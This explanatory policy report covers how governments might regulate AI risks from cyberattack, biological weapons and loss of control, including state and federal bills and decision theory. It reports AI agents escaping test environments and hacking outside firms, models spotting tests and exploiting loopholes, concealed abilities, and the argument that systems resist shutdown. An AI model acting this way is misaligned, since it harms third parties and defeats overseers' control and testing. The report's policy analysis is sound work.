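# Choosing regulatory tools for AI risks, from cyberattack to speculative catastrophe

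## The regulator's tools and the risks they are meant for

Governments that want to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence can choose from a small set of regulatory tools, which are legal ways of changing what people and firms do. They can set standards, require licences, make firms pay for harm, make them disclose what they know, or order them to stop. Governments already use most of these tools to regulate buildings, medicines, aircraft and power stations. Which tools can work depends on the risk, and above all on whether the harm has already happened, whether anyone can measure it and trace it to a firm, and whether that firm could pay for it.

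AI-enabled cyberattacks already have victims. In July 2026 an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks) escaped the sealed environment where its developer, OpenAI, was testing it and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. On 30 July Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. A legislator drafting a law on such attacks can ask the victims how the intruder got in and what the repairs cost.

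A law against an AI system escaping human control rests on much less evidence. Loss of control means that a system acts outside the control of its developer or user in a way they cannot readily stop. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports the unauthorized attacks as fact and describes the evasion of human control altogether as a fear about the future. The two partly overlap, since OpenAI's agent did leave the place where its developer meant to keep it. But no system has yet escaped control and caused mass casualties, so nobody can estimate the probability of that from past cases, which makes it a speculative risk. "Speculative" describes the evidence, and the risk may still turn out to be large.

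### The tools

A standard is a rule about how a firm must carry out an activity. Building codes, for example, set requirements such as the fire resistance of a wall, and an inspector can reject work that doesn't meet them.

Licensing prohibits anyone from carrying on an activity until a regulator has given them permission. In the United States a company cannot market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has accepted its evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and nobody can run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The applicant has to make the case for permission and cannot begin while the regulator considers it.

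Liability leaves a firm free to act but makes it compensate the people it harms. Under product liability law, someone scalded by a faulty pressure cooker can sue the manufacturer, and generally has to show that the cooker was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A manufacturer that expects such claims has a reason to take care in advance.

Disclosure duties require a firm to give information to the public or to a regulator. Listed companies, for example, publish accounts, and airlines report accidents. An audit adds an outsider who checks whether what the firm says about itself is true, or whether it has followed its own rules.

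An emergency order suspends or restricts an activity already under way because harm is imminent. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft until November 2020. The agency had certified the aircraft in 2017 but still needed the power to ground it.

Members of Congress have proposed nearly all of these tools for AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists two liability bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would create grounds for suing the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. It also lists the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to guard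 against the risks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The choice of tool here roughly follows the evidence, since the liability bills deal with hacking, which has victims who can sue, while the ban deals with systems whose worst effects are still conjecture.

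### Before the harm or after it

Standards and licences apply before harm occurs and liability applies afterwards, although the prospect of a lawsuit can change behaviour earlier. Other tools fall between the two. A regulator can issue an emergency order when harm is close, and a duty to report incidents means that lessons from a small failure can help prevent a larger one.

Setting standards and deciding liability claims require different information. A regulator who writes a standard has to predict which precautions will matter for every firm, and usually knows less about the technology than the firms do. A court hearing a claim doesn't have to make that prediction because it has the facts of one accident, but it does need a claimant, an identifiable defendant, proof that the defendant caused the loss, and enough money to cover the damages.

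Hugging Face could plausibly supply most of that. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later. Hugging Face also published a technical timeline of the attack, the kind of record a claim would rely on. A court could at least hear such a case, whether or not OpenAI would lose it.

Suppose an escaped system disabled hospitals across several countries. The losses could exceed the assets of any developer, the evidence of what the system did might be gone, and compensation could not undo the deaths. Liability is weakest in such a case, so the argument for acting in advance is strong. But a regulator also has the fewest past cases to learn from here, and is most likely to require the wrong precautions or forbid something harmless. Most disputes about regulating speculative AI risks stem from this difficulty.

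### Three kinds of rule

A government that acts in advance by setting standards can write them in three ways. Fire safety in a theatre illustrates all three.

A prescriptive rule specifies the measure the owner must take, such as making the stairs at least 44 inches wide. A performance standard specifies the result, such as the whole audience being able to get out before smoke blocks the exits, and lets the owner choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the owner to work out where a fire could start, write a plan for preventing it and for evacuating the building, train the staff, and follow the plan.

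A prescriptive rule might require an AI developer to keep a model's weights (the numerical parameters produced by training, which a thief would need to copy the model) on computers with no internet connection. A performance standard might require the developer's safeguards, in a specified test, to block a stated share of requests for help with a weapon. A management-based rule would require the developer to write and follow a safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models.

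Each kind of rule requires the regulator to know something different. An inspector can check a prescriptive rule with a tape measure, but whoever wrote it had to know that 44 inches was enough. A performance standard requires agreement on how to measure the result, which is hard when the result is the absence of an event that has never happened. A management-based rule requires the least technical knowledge from the regulator and the most trust in the firm, which can write a weak plan and follow it faithfully. Recent frontier AI laws rely heavily on management-based rules.

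### Frontier models, training compute and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, legislators have usually defined these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning.

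A developer with 30,000 advanced AI chips would need a little over three months to reach 10²⁶ operations, if each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer gets 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the total is 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. The same developer would cross that threshold in about ten days.

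A developer can count compute before the model is finished, but compute is only a proxy for danger. A July 2026 bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) instead defines a frontier model by "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health and safety. This definition is closer to what legislators care about, but someone has to test the model to know whether the law applies.

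Catastrophic risk, in recent US frontier AI laws and bills, means a risk of mass casualties or of about $1 billion in damage from a single incident, with wording that varies. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

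- the model gives help, not publicly available, in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

So one definition covers cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, although the evidence for them differs greatly. The hacking cases of 2026 are good evidence that AI agents can break into companies, but nothing in the public accounts suggests harm near the definition's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A legislator who infers from these cases that an agent could do a thousand times more damage is making a forecast.

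### The law in December 2026

The European Union and several US states have binding AI rules, while the US federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, gives the dates for the state rules and notes that the federal proposals are not yet law.

| Measure | Main tools | Status | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation and disclosure; risk assessment and incident reports for models with systemic risk | Binding | Duties since August 2025; European Commission can fine since August 2026 |
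| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Published safety frameworks; incident reports | Binding | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety frameworks; incident reports | Enacted, not yet binding | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent compliance audits | Enacted, audit duty not yet binding | Audits begin in 2028 |
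| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal and external auditors | Voluntary | Signed September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Safety frameworks; incident reports; audits; emergency orders | Pending | Introduced July 2026; under revision in November |

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord with President Donald Trump. The companies promised to follow it, but it is not legally binding. AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

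His administration has also tried to remove state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, a White House framework of March 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws by implication. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of the three is a statute. The frontier laws in the table remain law, and states may add more. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

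The FRONTIER Act is the federal proposal that combines the most tools. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo yearly audits, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would license independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are adequate, but developers would not need a licence to train or release a model. The summary lists civil penalties that federal and state attorneys general could seek, but no new right for victims to sue.

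Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewritten version, but not the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The changes include wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. The July bill lapses if it has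 not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the rewritten version will probably have to be introduced as a new bill. The president, who has resisted anything he thinks could slow the industry, would also have to sign it, or both chambers would have to override his veto by a two-thirds vote.

The biggest change in the outline concerns state laws. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that under the November outline, the federal rules would become a floor, and state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Illinois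 could then keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones. Without a full text, it is unclear who would decide which of two differently worded audit requirements is more protective.

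## Describing the risk before choosing a rule

A regulatory tool that works against cyberattack may do nothing about biological weapons or loss of control. Long prison terms for misuse might deter a cybercriminal but would have no effect on an AI system that attacks without being told to. A regulator can avoid many such mismatches by answering seven questions about the risk before choosing a tool.

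- Who causes the harm? Criminal penalties and identity checks on customers work against a malicious user, while liability and safety standards work on a careless developer. If the system itself does something nobody intended, the law can only reach the firm that built or ran it.
- What grade of evidence supports the risk? Past cases allow a regulator to estimate losses and write specific rules. Without them a detailed prescriptive rule is mostly guesswork, though reporting duties and management-based rules remain usable.
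- Can the harm be reversed, and how fast does it unfold? Compensation suits losses that money can repair. Irreversible harm calls for standards or licensing, and an emergency order helps only if officials can act before the harm is complete.
- Can anyone trace the harm to a firm? If not, the victim has nobody to sue and liability fails.
- Can anyone measure safety against it? A performance standard needs a test, and so does a licensing authority that has to decide whether a model is safe enough.
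- Is there a chokepoint, meaning a step that an attacker must pass and that a few identifiable firms control? A rule for those firms can work even when the police cannot find the attacker.
- Who can prevent the harm most cheaply? That person or firm is the natural target for a duty or for liability, provided the law can reach them.

### Four grades of evidence

There is no official scale for evidence about AI risks. The four grades used here start with the evidence least open to dispute.

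A harm is observed if it has happened to someone outside a test. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example.

A harm is demonstrated in tests if researchers have produced the dangerous behaviour, or one step towards the harm, under controlled conditions. Arbel, Tokson and Lin's *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked one of Meta's language models for help in acquiring the 1918 influenza virus. The model refused, but it answered after the researchers spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards. The experiment demonstrated that the model's safeguards could be removed cheaply, but not that a novice could have made the virus. Arbel and colleagues point out that the recipe is not the hardest part of a biological attack.

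A harm is extrapolated from trends if it would occur if a trend already seen in observations or tests continued. Suppose the costliest break-in by an AI agent so far had caused $2 million in damage, and that this record doubled every year. Nine doublings would take it to $1,024 million, past the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in nine years. If it doubled every six months, it would get there in four and a half. The estimate depends heavily on the doubling time, and the trend may not last.

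A harm is argued from theory if the case for it rests on a chain of reasoning and no incident, test or trend comes close to the harm itself. One well-known argument is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. That may be right, but a regulator cannot learn from the argument alone how strong the tendency would be in a real system, or whether developers could train it away.

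Each grade applies to a specific claim about a harm, including the harm's size. Break-ins by AI agents have been observed, but a $1 billion attack by one is at best extrapolated, and the claim that one could escape and kill large numbers of people still rests mainly on theory. Citing the July incident as proof of such an escape treats a claim with the lowest grade as if it had the highest.

### Low probability, unknown probability and unlisted outcomes

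People call a risk "speculative" in three different situations. In the easiest one, the probability is known and low. If a drug injures the liver of 1 patient in 10,000, it will injure about 100 in a million, and a regulator can weigh those injuries against the lives the drug saves. Insurance and numerical safety targets work well for such risks.

In other cases, such as the release of a pathogen made with AI help, an analyst can describe the event but has no basis for giving it a probability. A record with no such events doesn't show that the probability is low. If an event occurs at random and at a constant rate, ten years without one are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as 0.3 a year, or roughly one event every three years. For AI the rate is unlikely even to be constant, because the models and the people using them keep changing.

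Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that frontier AI adds a deeper difficulty because some of its possible harms are not on anyone's list. Nobody can give a current example, since naming a harm adds it to the list. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, but an analyst with an incomplete list cannot know how much probability to leave for the missing outcomes. A rule that names particular harms will also miss any unlisted ones, though a duty to report any serious malfunction, or a broadly worded power to suspend a system, could still cover them.

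### What scenarios can and cannot supply

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those they have not yet imagined. Dark speculation is their method for moving events from the third category into the second. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. The teams then repeat the exercise with a new story.

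The US government's terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. No such attack has happened, but the scenario specifies the street corner, bomb size and wind direction, so insurers can look up which buildings and workers they cover there.

The case for using scenarios to assess AI risk is partly arithmetic. If λ is the expected number of events a year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. Suppose AI agents cause two break-ins a year at $5 million each, for an expected loss of $10 million. Underwriters then study a scenario that would cost $20 billion and estimate its chance at 1 in 500 a year, which adds $40 million. An analyst who counts only past events reports $10 million instead of $50 million. In the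 paper's model, an analyst who doesn't use scenarios might still think of the event unprompted, with probability π, and so underestimates the expected yearly loss by an average of (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ × ξ is now the scenario's $40 million. If π is one quarter, the average shortfall is $30 million.

But the $40 million depends on the figure of 1 in 500. At 1 in 5,000 it would be $4 million, and no past cases show which is closer to the truth. The Atlanta exercise is little help because insurers were asked to estimate losses, not probabilities. The paper concedes that without a real catastrophe there is no "reality check" on the underwriters. Its model allows for errors in their loss estimates but assumes that the errors average out to zero, which they would not do if the underwriters were all too fearful or all too complacent.

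Carpenter and colleagues think that even biased speculation is better than none, as long as it produces new scenarios. That is plausible for identifying more things to guard against, but less convincing for the final estimate, since a wrong number that looks precise could mislead a legislator more than no number at all. To limit inflated fears, they keep the storytellers separate from the underwriters, who can then dismiss a frightening story as very unlikely. They also warn against adopting the strictest rule merely because an exercise ended in disaster.

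Scenarios are more useful for finding places to intervene. If an attacker needs a model's help and then access to a laboratory, the authorities have two chances to stop the attack, and a regulator can ask which firm controls each step. However, any set of scenarios will be incomplete. Publishing them could also give attackers ideas, or help a system with harmful goals choose a course of action its overseers had not prepared for, so the paper suggests keeping some scenarios private.

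### Speed, reversibility and the cheapest way to prevent harm

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, set out seven factors for designing AI rules:

- whether to prevent a harm or respond to it;
- whether to strengthen the potential victims or restrict the attackers;
- how a rule affects the concentration of power;
- how far upstream it applies, from chip makers down to users;
- whether anyone can enforce it;
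- who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost;
- whether regulation is the right tool at all.

They warn that the factors often conflict, and applying them to cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control shows where.

Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention when a harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy to arrive in time. Biological weapons are the clearest case, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. An attacker would probably need months to prepare, though, which leaves time to notice a suspicious request or purchase. Cyberattacks can be over in hours, but a company with good backups can restore much of what it lost, which leaves more room to respond afterwards. For loss of control, both reversibility and speed are uncertain. A developer can shut down an agent within minutes if it runs on the developer's own computers, but if the agent had copied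 itself to machines in several countries, there might be nobody who could shut down every copy.

In tort law, the least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that this may be the user for deliberate misuse, and the developer or the firm deploying the system for unpredictable failures. A hacker can prevent an attack at no cost by not carrying it out, but may be anonymous or abroad. Heavier sentences won't help much because, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A regulator then has to rely on the least-cost avoider it can reach, such as a developer that can block requests or a software company that can repair its products. The least-cost avoider is clearer for loss of control, because the developer designs the system and decides how to contain it.

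For biological weapons, the parties regulators can reach include suppliers of materials and equipment. Curl and Rozenshtein describe online marketplaces and similar platforms as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. But a supplier that screens a million orders a year and wrongly flags 1% of them has to investigate about 10,000 innocent customers to find perhaps one or two dangerous ones.

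Rules that apply further upstream are easier to enforce but blunter. Nvidia designs 80–95% of AI chips, by the paper's figures, and a single company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading chip factories use. A government can supervise a few such firms fairly easily, but a limit on chips affects medical research as much as weapons research. This bluntness matters most for cyberattack, because defenders need to find flaws in software to repair them, and a model that cannot find flaws is less useful to them too. Paying for better defences may achieve more than restricting models, and Curl and Rozenshtein recommend the defensive approach wherever possible.

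Restricting detailed help with dangerous pathogens probably does society less harm, because far fewer people have a legitimate need for it, though vaccine researchers do. For loss of control, a rule aimed at users could come too late, because a system can escape during testing, as OpenAI's agent did.

### Two common mistakes

The term "catastrophic AI risk" covers different risks that may need different rules. Curl and Rozenshtein object to the media's use of "AI legislation" for both Colorado's law on biased automated decisions and California's SB 53, which have almost nothing in common. Their own list of harms has a milder version of this problem, since it groups hacking with biological weapons under "security threats" and has no separate heading for loss of control. A legislator who sees liability work for hacking victims may wrongly assume it will also work for a pathogen that nobody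 can trace to a model. Conversely, a licensing system built to prevent loss of control in the newest models would do little to stop a criminal from using an older model that anyone can download.

Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, want governments to regulate AI as one technology, starting at the research stage. They argue that laws for particular applications are not enough, because models acquire abilities their designers did not program and their inner workings are opaque. This is a good argument for some shared duties on developers, especially to address unlisted harms. But someone still has to decide what a developer should test, and testing whether a model refuses to help with a pathogen doesn't show whether an agent can break out of its test environment.

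The other mistake is never updating the description. When Curl and Rozenshtein wrote about cybersecurity in March 2026, they were mainly concerned with people using AI to attack others or exploiting flaws in AI products. Four months later the intruder at Hugging Face was a developer's own agent, and a regulator still thinking only about malicious users would have missed it. Reassuring evidence can also become outdated. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That finding covers only the models the teams used. Ratings can also fall, for instance if someone develops a reliable test of containment. A regulator should therefore date each rating and say in advance what would lead it to review that rating.

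### The three risks rated

The ratings below are judgments as of December 2026, and the evidence for them belongs with the detailed discussion of each risk. Loss of control scores worst on measurement, partly because testing may not reveal abilities that a system conceals, a problem Carpenter and colleagues point out.

| Question | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
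| Who causes it? | Malicious users; sometimes a developer's own agent | Malicious users | The system itself, when a developer or user fails to contain it |
| Grade of evidence | Observed for break-ins; extrapolated for $1 billion in damage | Demonstrated in tests for help with some steps; extrapolated for mass casualties | Observed for escapes from test environments; argued from theory for catastrophe |
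| Reversible? | Partly: data often, deaths and leaked secrets never | No, once a pathogen is spreading | Unknown; perhaps not if copies are out of reach |
| How fast? | Hours to days | Probably months to prepare, then days to weeks to spread | Unknown |
| Traceable to a firm? | Sometimes, if there are good records | Rarely | Usually, while the developer runs the system |
| Is safety measurable? | Partly, through simulated attacks | Partly, through tests of knowledge and refusals | Poorly |
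| Is there a chokepoint? | Weak: attackers can use downloadable models | Fairly strong: suppliers of materials and equipment | Fairly strong while such systems need large data centres |
| Cheapest preventer within reach | Developers, software companies and potential targets | Developers and suppliers | Developers |

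## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

Once a regulator has rated the evidence for a risk, someone still has to decide whether the evidence justifies a rule. That depends partly on who makes the rule, because courts usually ask for more evidence from an agency than from a legislature. It also depends on how much the rule would waste if the fear proved unfounded, which might be some staff time for a duty to report incidents but years of research for a ban.

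### What courts require from a regulator

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA had little evidence of harm at or below 10 parts per million, but its policy was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level and to set the lowest limit industry could achieve. Anyone who disagreed had to prove that a safe level existed.

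The Supreme Court refused to enforce the new limit. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) wrote that OSHA first had to show that a "significant risk" of harm more likely than not existed at the existing limit. A risk could be significant even if the harm itself was unlikely. Stevens wrote that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from breathing petrol vapour might well be significant, while a 1 in a billion chance from drinking chlorinated water clearly would not be.

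An industry witness had estimated that exposure under the old limit would kill at most two workers in 30,000 every six years. That is 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is much closer to the petrol example than to the water example. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant. Instead, it rejected the estimate and lost because it had made no finding of its own about the size of the risk.

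The decision did not require certainty. OSHA could rely on the best available evidence, and could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. The following year, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a cotton dust standard, ruling that OSHA did not have to weigh the standard's costs against its benefits.

The European Union's courts tolerate more uncertainty. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate risk to public health. The manufacturer, Pfizer, challenged the ban, but the Court of First Instance rejected all of its claims in 2002, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

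*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99) allows authorities to act before they have conclusive proof of whether a risk is real or how serious it would be. But as the commentary *Precautionary Principle* explains, they may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or rely on "mere conjecture". They must first assess how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. The political institutions then decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

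The European test is easier to meet, but under either decision a regulator can't act only because something hasn't been proven safe. If a similar US statute covered AI, an agency could probably use recorded cases to justify a rule against break-ins by AI agents. To justify a rule against a catastrophic escape, it would need substantial evidence that the risk was probably large enough to be significant, and no experiment has produced an estimate of that kind. A European regulator might lose if it had only the argument for that risk, but it would have a better chance if it could point to tests of some steps in the argument, such as whether models try to avoid being shut down.

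### Why a legislature can act on less

The benzene decision limits agencies because of how Congress worded a statute, and Congress can word new laws differently. OSHA's statute told it to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and Stevens read those words as requiring a significant risk. He also noted that in some other laws on toxic substances, Congress had made companies prove that a substance was safe. Congress could likewise make AI companies prove that their models are safe.

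When someone challenges an ordinary economic law under the US Constitution, courts ask only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for it. The Supreme Court has held that reasoned speculation is enough, even without data. The usual justification, which Justice Marshall gave in his dissent in the benzene case, is that courts presume voters and their representatives will correct unwise laws. Agency staff, by contrast, are not elected and have only the authority the legislature has given them.

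This freedom has limits. US courts more strictly examine laws that restrict or compel speech, which could affect some disclosure duties. In the EU, the precautionary principle also binds the legislature. In *Blaise* (C-616/17), a 2019 case discussed in *Fact or Fiction*, the Court of Justice considered whether the EU's pesticide law was cautious enough and found nothing that made it invalid.

A legislature that wants an agency to act on thin evidence should therefore say so in the statute and specify how little evidence is enough. Stevens warned that if OSHA could regulate any carcinogen without establishing how large the risk was, the law might delegate so much legislative power that it was unconstitutional. The FRONTIER Act's "foreseeable and material risk" is one attempt at a threshold. Legislators also have to decide when acting is wise, not just when a court would allow it.

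### What a rule would have to achieve

Regulators can use breakeven analysis to judge a rule when nobody knows the probability of the harm. They calculate how much the rule must reduce the risk for its benefits to equal its costs, then judge whether that reduction is plausible. If a rule costs C a year and the event would cause a loss of L, the rule must cut the event's annual probability by C ÷ L.

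The figures below are illustrative. The rule costs $200 million a year, and the last column assumes that it halves the risk.

| Loss from one event | Cut in annual probability needed | The same cut as a fraction | Annual probability without the rule, if the rule halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 percentage points | 1 in 5 | 40% |
| $100 billion | 0.2 percentage points | 1 in 500 | 0.4% |
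| $10 trillion | 0.002 percentage points | 1 in 50,000 | 0.004% |

A rule that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk of a $1 billion loss pays for itself only if such losses would happen in two years out of five without it. The public record of AI-enabled attacks shows nothing close to that rate, so supporters would need to show that the rule also prevents smaller losses. Preventing 40 break-ins a year at $5 million each would cover the whole cost, and a regulator could use insurance data to check whether the rule prevents that many.

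In the $100 billion case, a 0.4% annual probability means one event every 250 years on average, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the true probability is higher or lower.

Almost any rule passes a cost-benefit test when the possible loss is $10 trillion, or roughly a million deaths at $10 million each. An audit requirement would have to cut the probability of that loss by only 1 in 50,000, and nobody can show that it wouldn't. A rule costing 100 times as much would need a cut of only 0.2 percentage points. Even opposite rules can pass, because each side has to claim only a tiny effect. A ban on publishing model weights might reduce the risk by keeping them from attackers, while a duty to publish them might reduce it by letting outside researchers find dangerous flaws.

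*Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to cost-benefit analysis of existential risks because "almost any cost can appear worth bearing" when humanity's survival is at stake. It suggests comparing the cost-effectiveness of different rules instead. Suppose one containment rule costs $200 million and stops 60% of escapes in a realistic simulation, while another costs $150 million and stops 30%. The first costs about $3.3 million per percentage point and the second $5 million. The regulator can prefer the first without knowing how likely an escape is, although the comparison does not show that either rule is worth having.

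### Expected value, maximin and the ground between

Decision theorists have proposed several ways to choose between options when the worst outcome is very bad. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a government has three options. It can do nothing. It can require audits, which cost $200 million a year and halve the probability of the catastrophe. Or it can ban the activity, which costs $50 billion a year in lost benefits and makes the catastrophe impossible.

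Under the expected-value rule, the government chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. If the annual probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $100 million and audits $250 million, including the remaining risk, so the government should do nothing. At 1%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $1 billion and audits $700 million, so audits are better. The ban is best only if the catastrophe is almost certain. This method uses all the available information, but it requires a probability, and a small error in that probability can reverse the decision.

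Under maximin, a regulator ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome costs $100 billion with no rule and $50 billion with the ban, so the regulator would choose the ban even if the catastrophe had a one in a billion chance. Audits rank last because they make the catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, so their worst outcome is the catastrophe plus $200 million in audit fees. A government that followed maximin strictly would reject most of the tools in AI law, because they only lower the odds of harm.

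The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a position between these two, which he calls the catastrophic harm precautionary principle. In its milder forms, regulators consider catastrophic outcomes even when they are unlikely, and pay for a margin of safety, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. At a 0.1% probability, audits cost $200 million to remove $50 million of expected loss. A government could still choose them if it thought the economy might recover less well from one $100 billion shock than from 100 separate losses of $1 billion. Sunstein allows maximin in a narrower set of cases, where nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it is not too expensive and does not create dangers of a similar size.

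Loss of control arguably meets the first two of these conditions, and most of the dispute is about the third. Sunstein himself is a leading critic of broader versions of the precautionary principle, because precautions carry their own risks. A principle that forbids every step that might cause grave harm would also forbid many regulations. CEI gives the example of an AI pause, which might restrain careful developers and leave the most capable systems to rogue states or criminals. If the pause raised the probability of a $10 trillion loss by 0.002 points, it would cancel the entire benefit in the last row of the table above.

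CEI goes further and says that resilience, meaning reliance on markets and recovery, should be the default. It compares resilience with prevention in eight scenarios and finds resilience clearly better in four and prevention in none. This argument is weak because CEI counts scenarios without weighing how bad each one is, and recovery is of little use after a harm that few people survive. But it is hard to dispute the more modest point that a regulator has to estimate the dangers of acting as well as those of waiting.

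### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to act. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that do not work and are hard to remove, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

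Evidence about AI can go out of date quickly. The assessment reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If that length keeps tripling every year, then by the time a study that takes 18 months to run and publish comes out, the newest systems will handle tasks about five times as long as the systems it studied could. The assessment covers research published before December 2025, so it could not cover the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

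Waiting for conclusive tests may not give a regulator better evidence, because the tests may become less informative in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

The dilemma is much milder for cyberattacks, on which regulators now have solid empirical evidence, than for harms that depend on future abilities. For those harms, Bengio and colleagues rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they define as a situation with no clear path to regaining control. Most US bills define it less strictly.

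In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In effect, they adopted the policy OSHA had tried to impose for benzene, which was to act unless safety could be demonstrated. A company can make that choice about its own product at its own expense, but a regulator would need statutory authority to require it of every developer.

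### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

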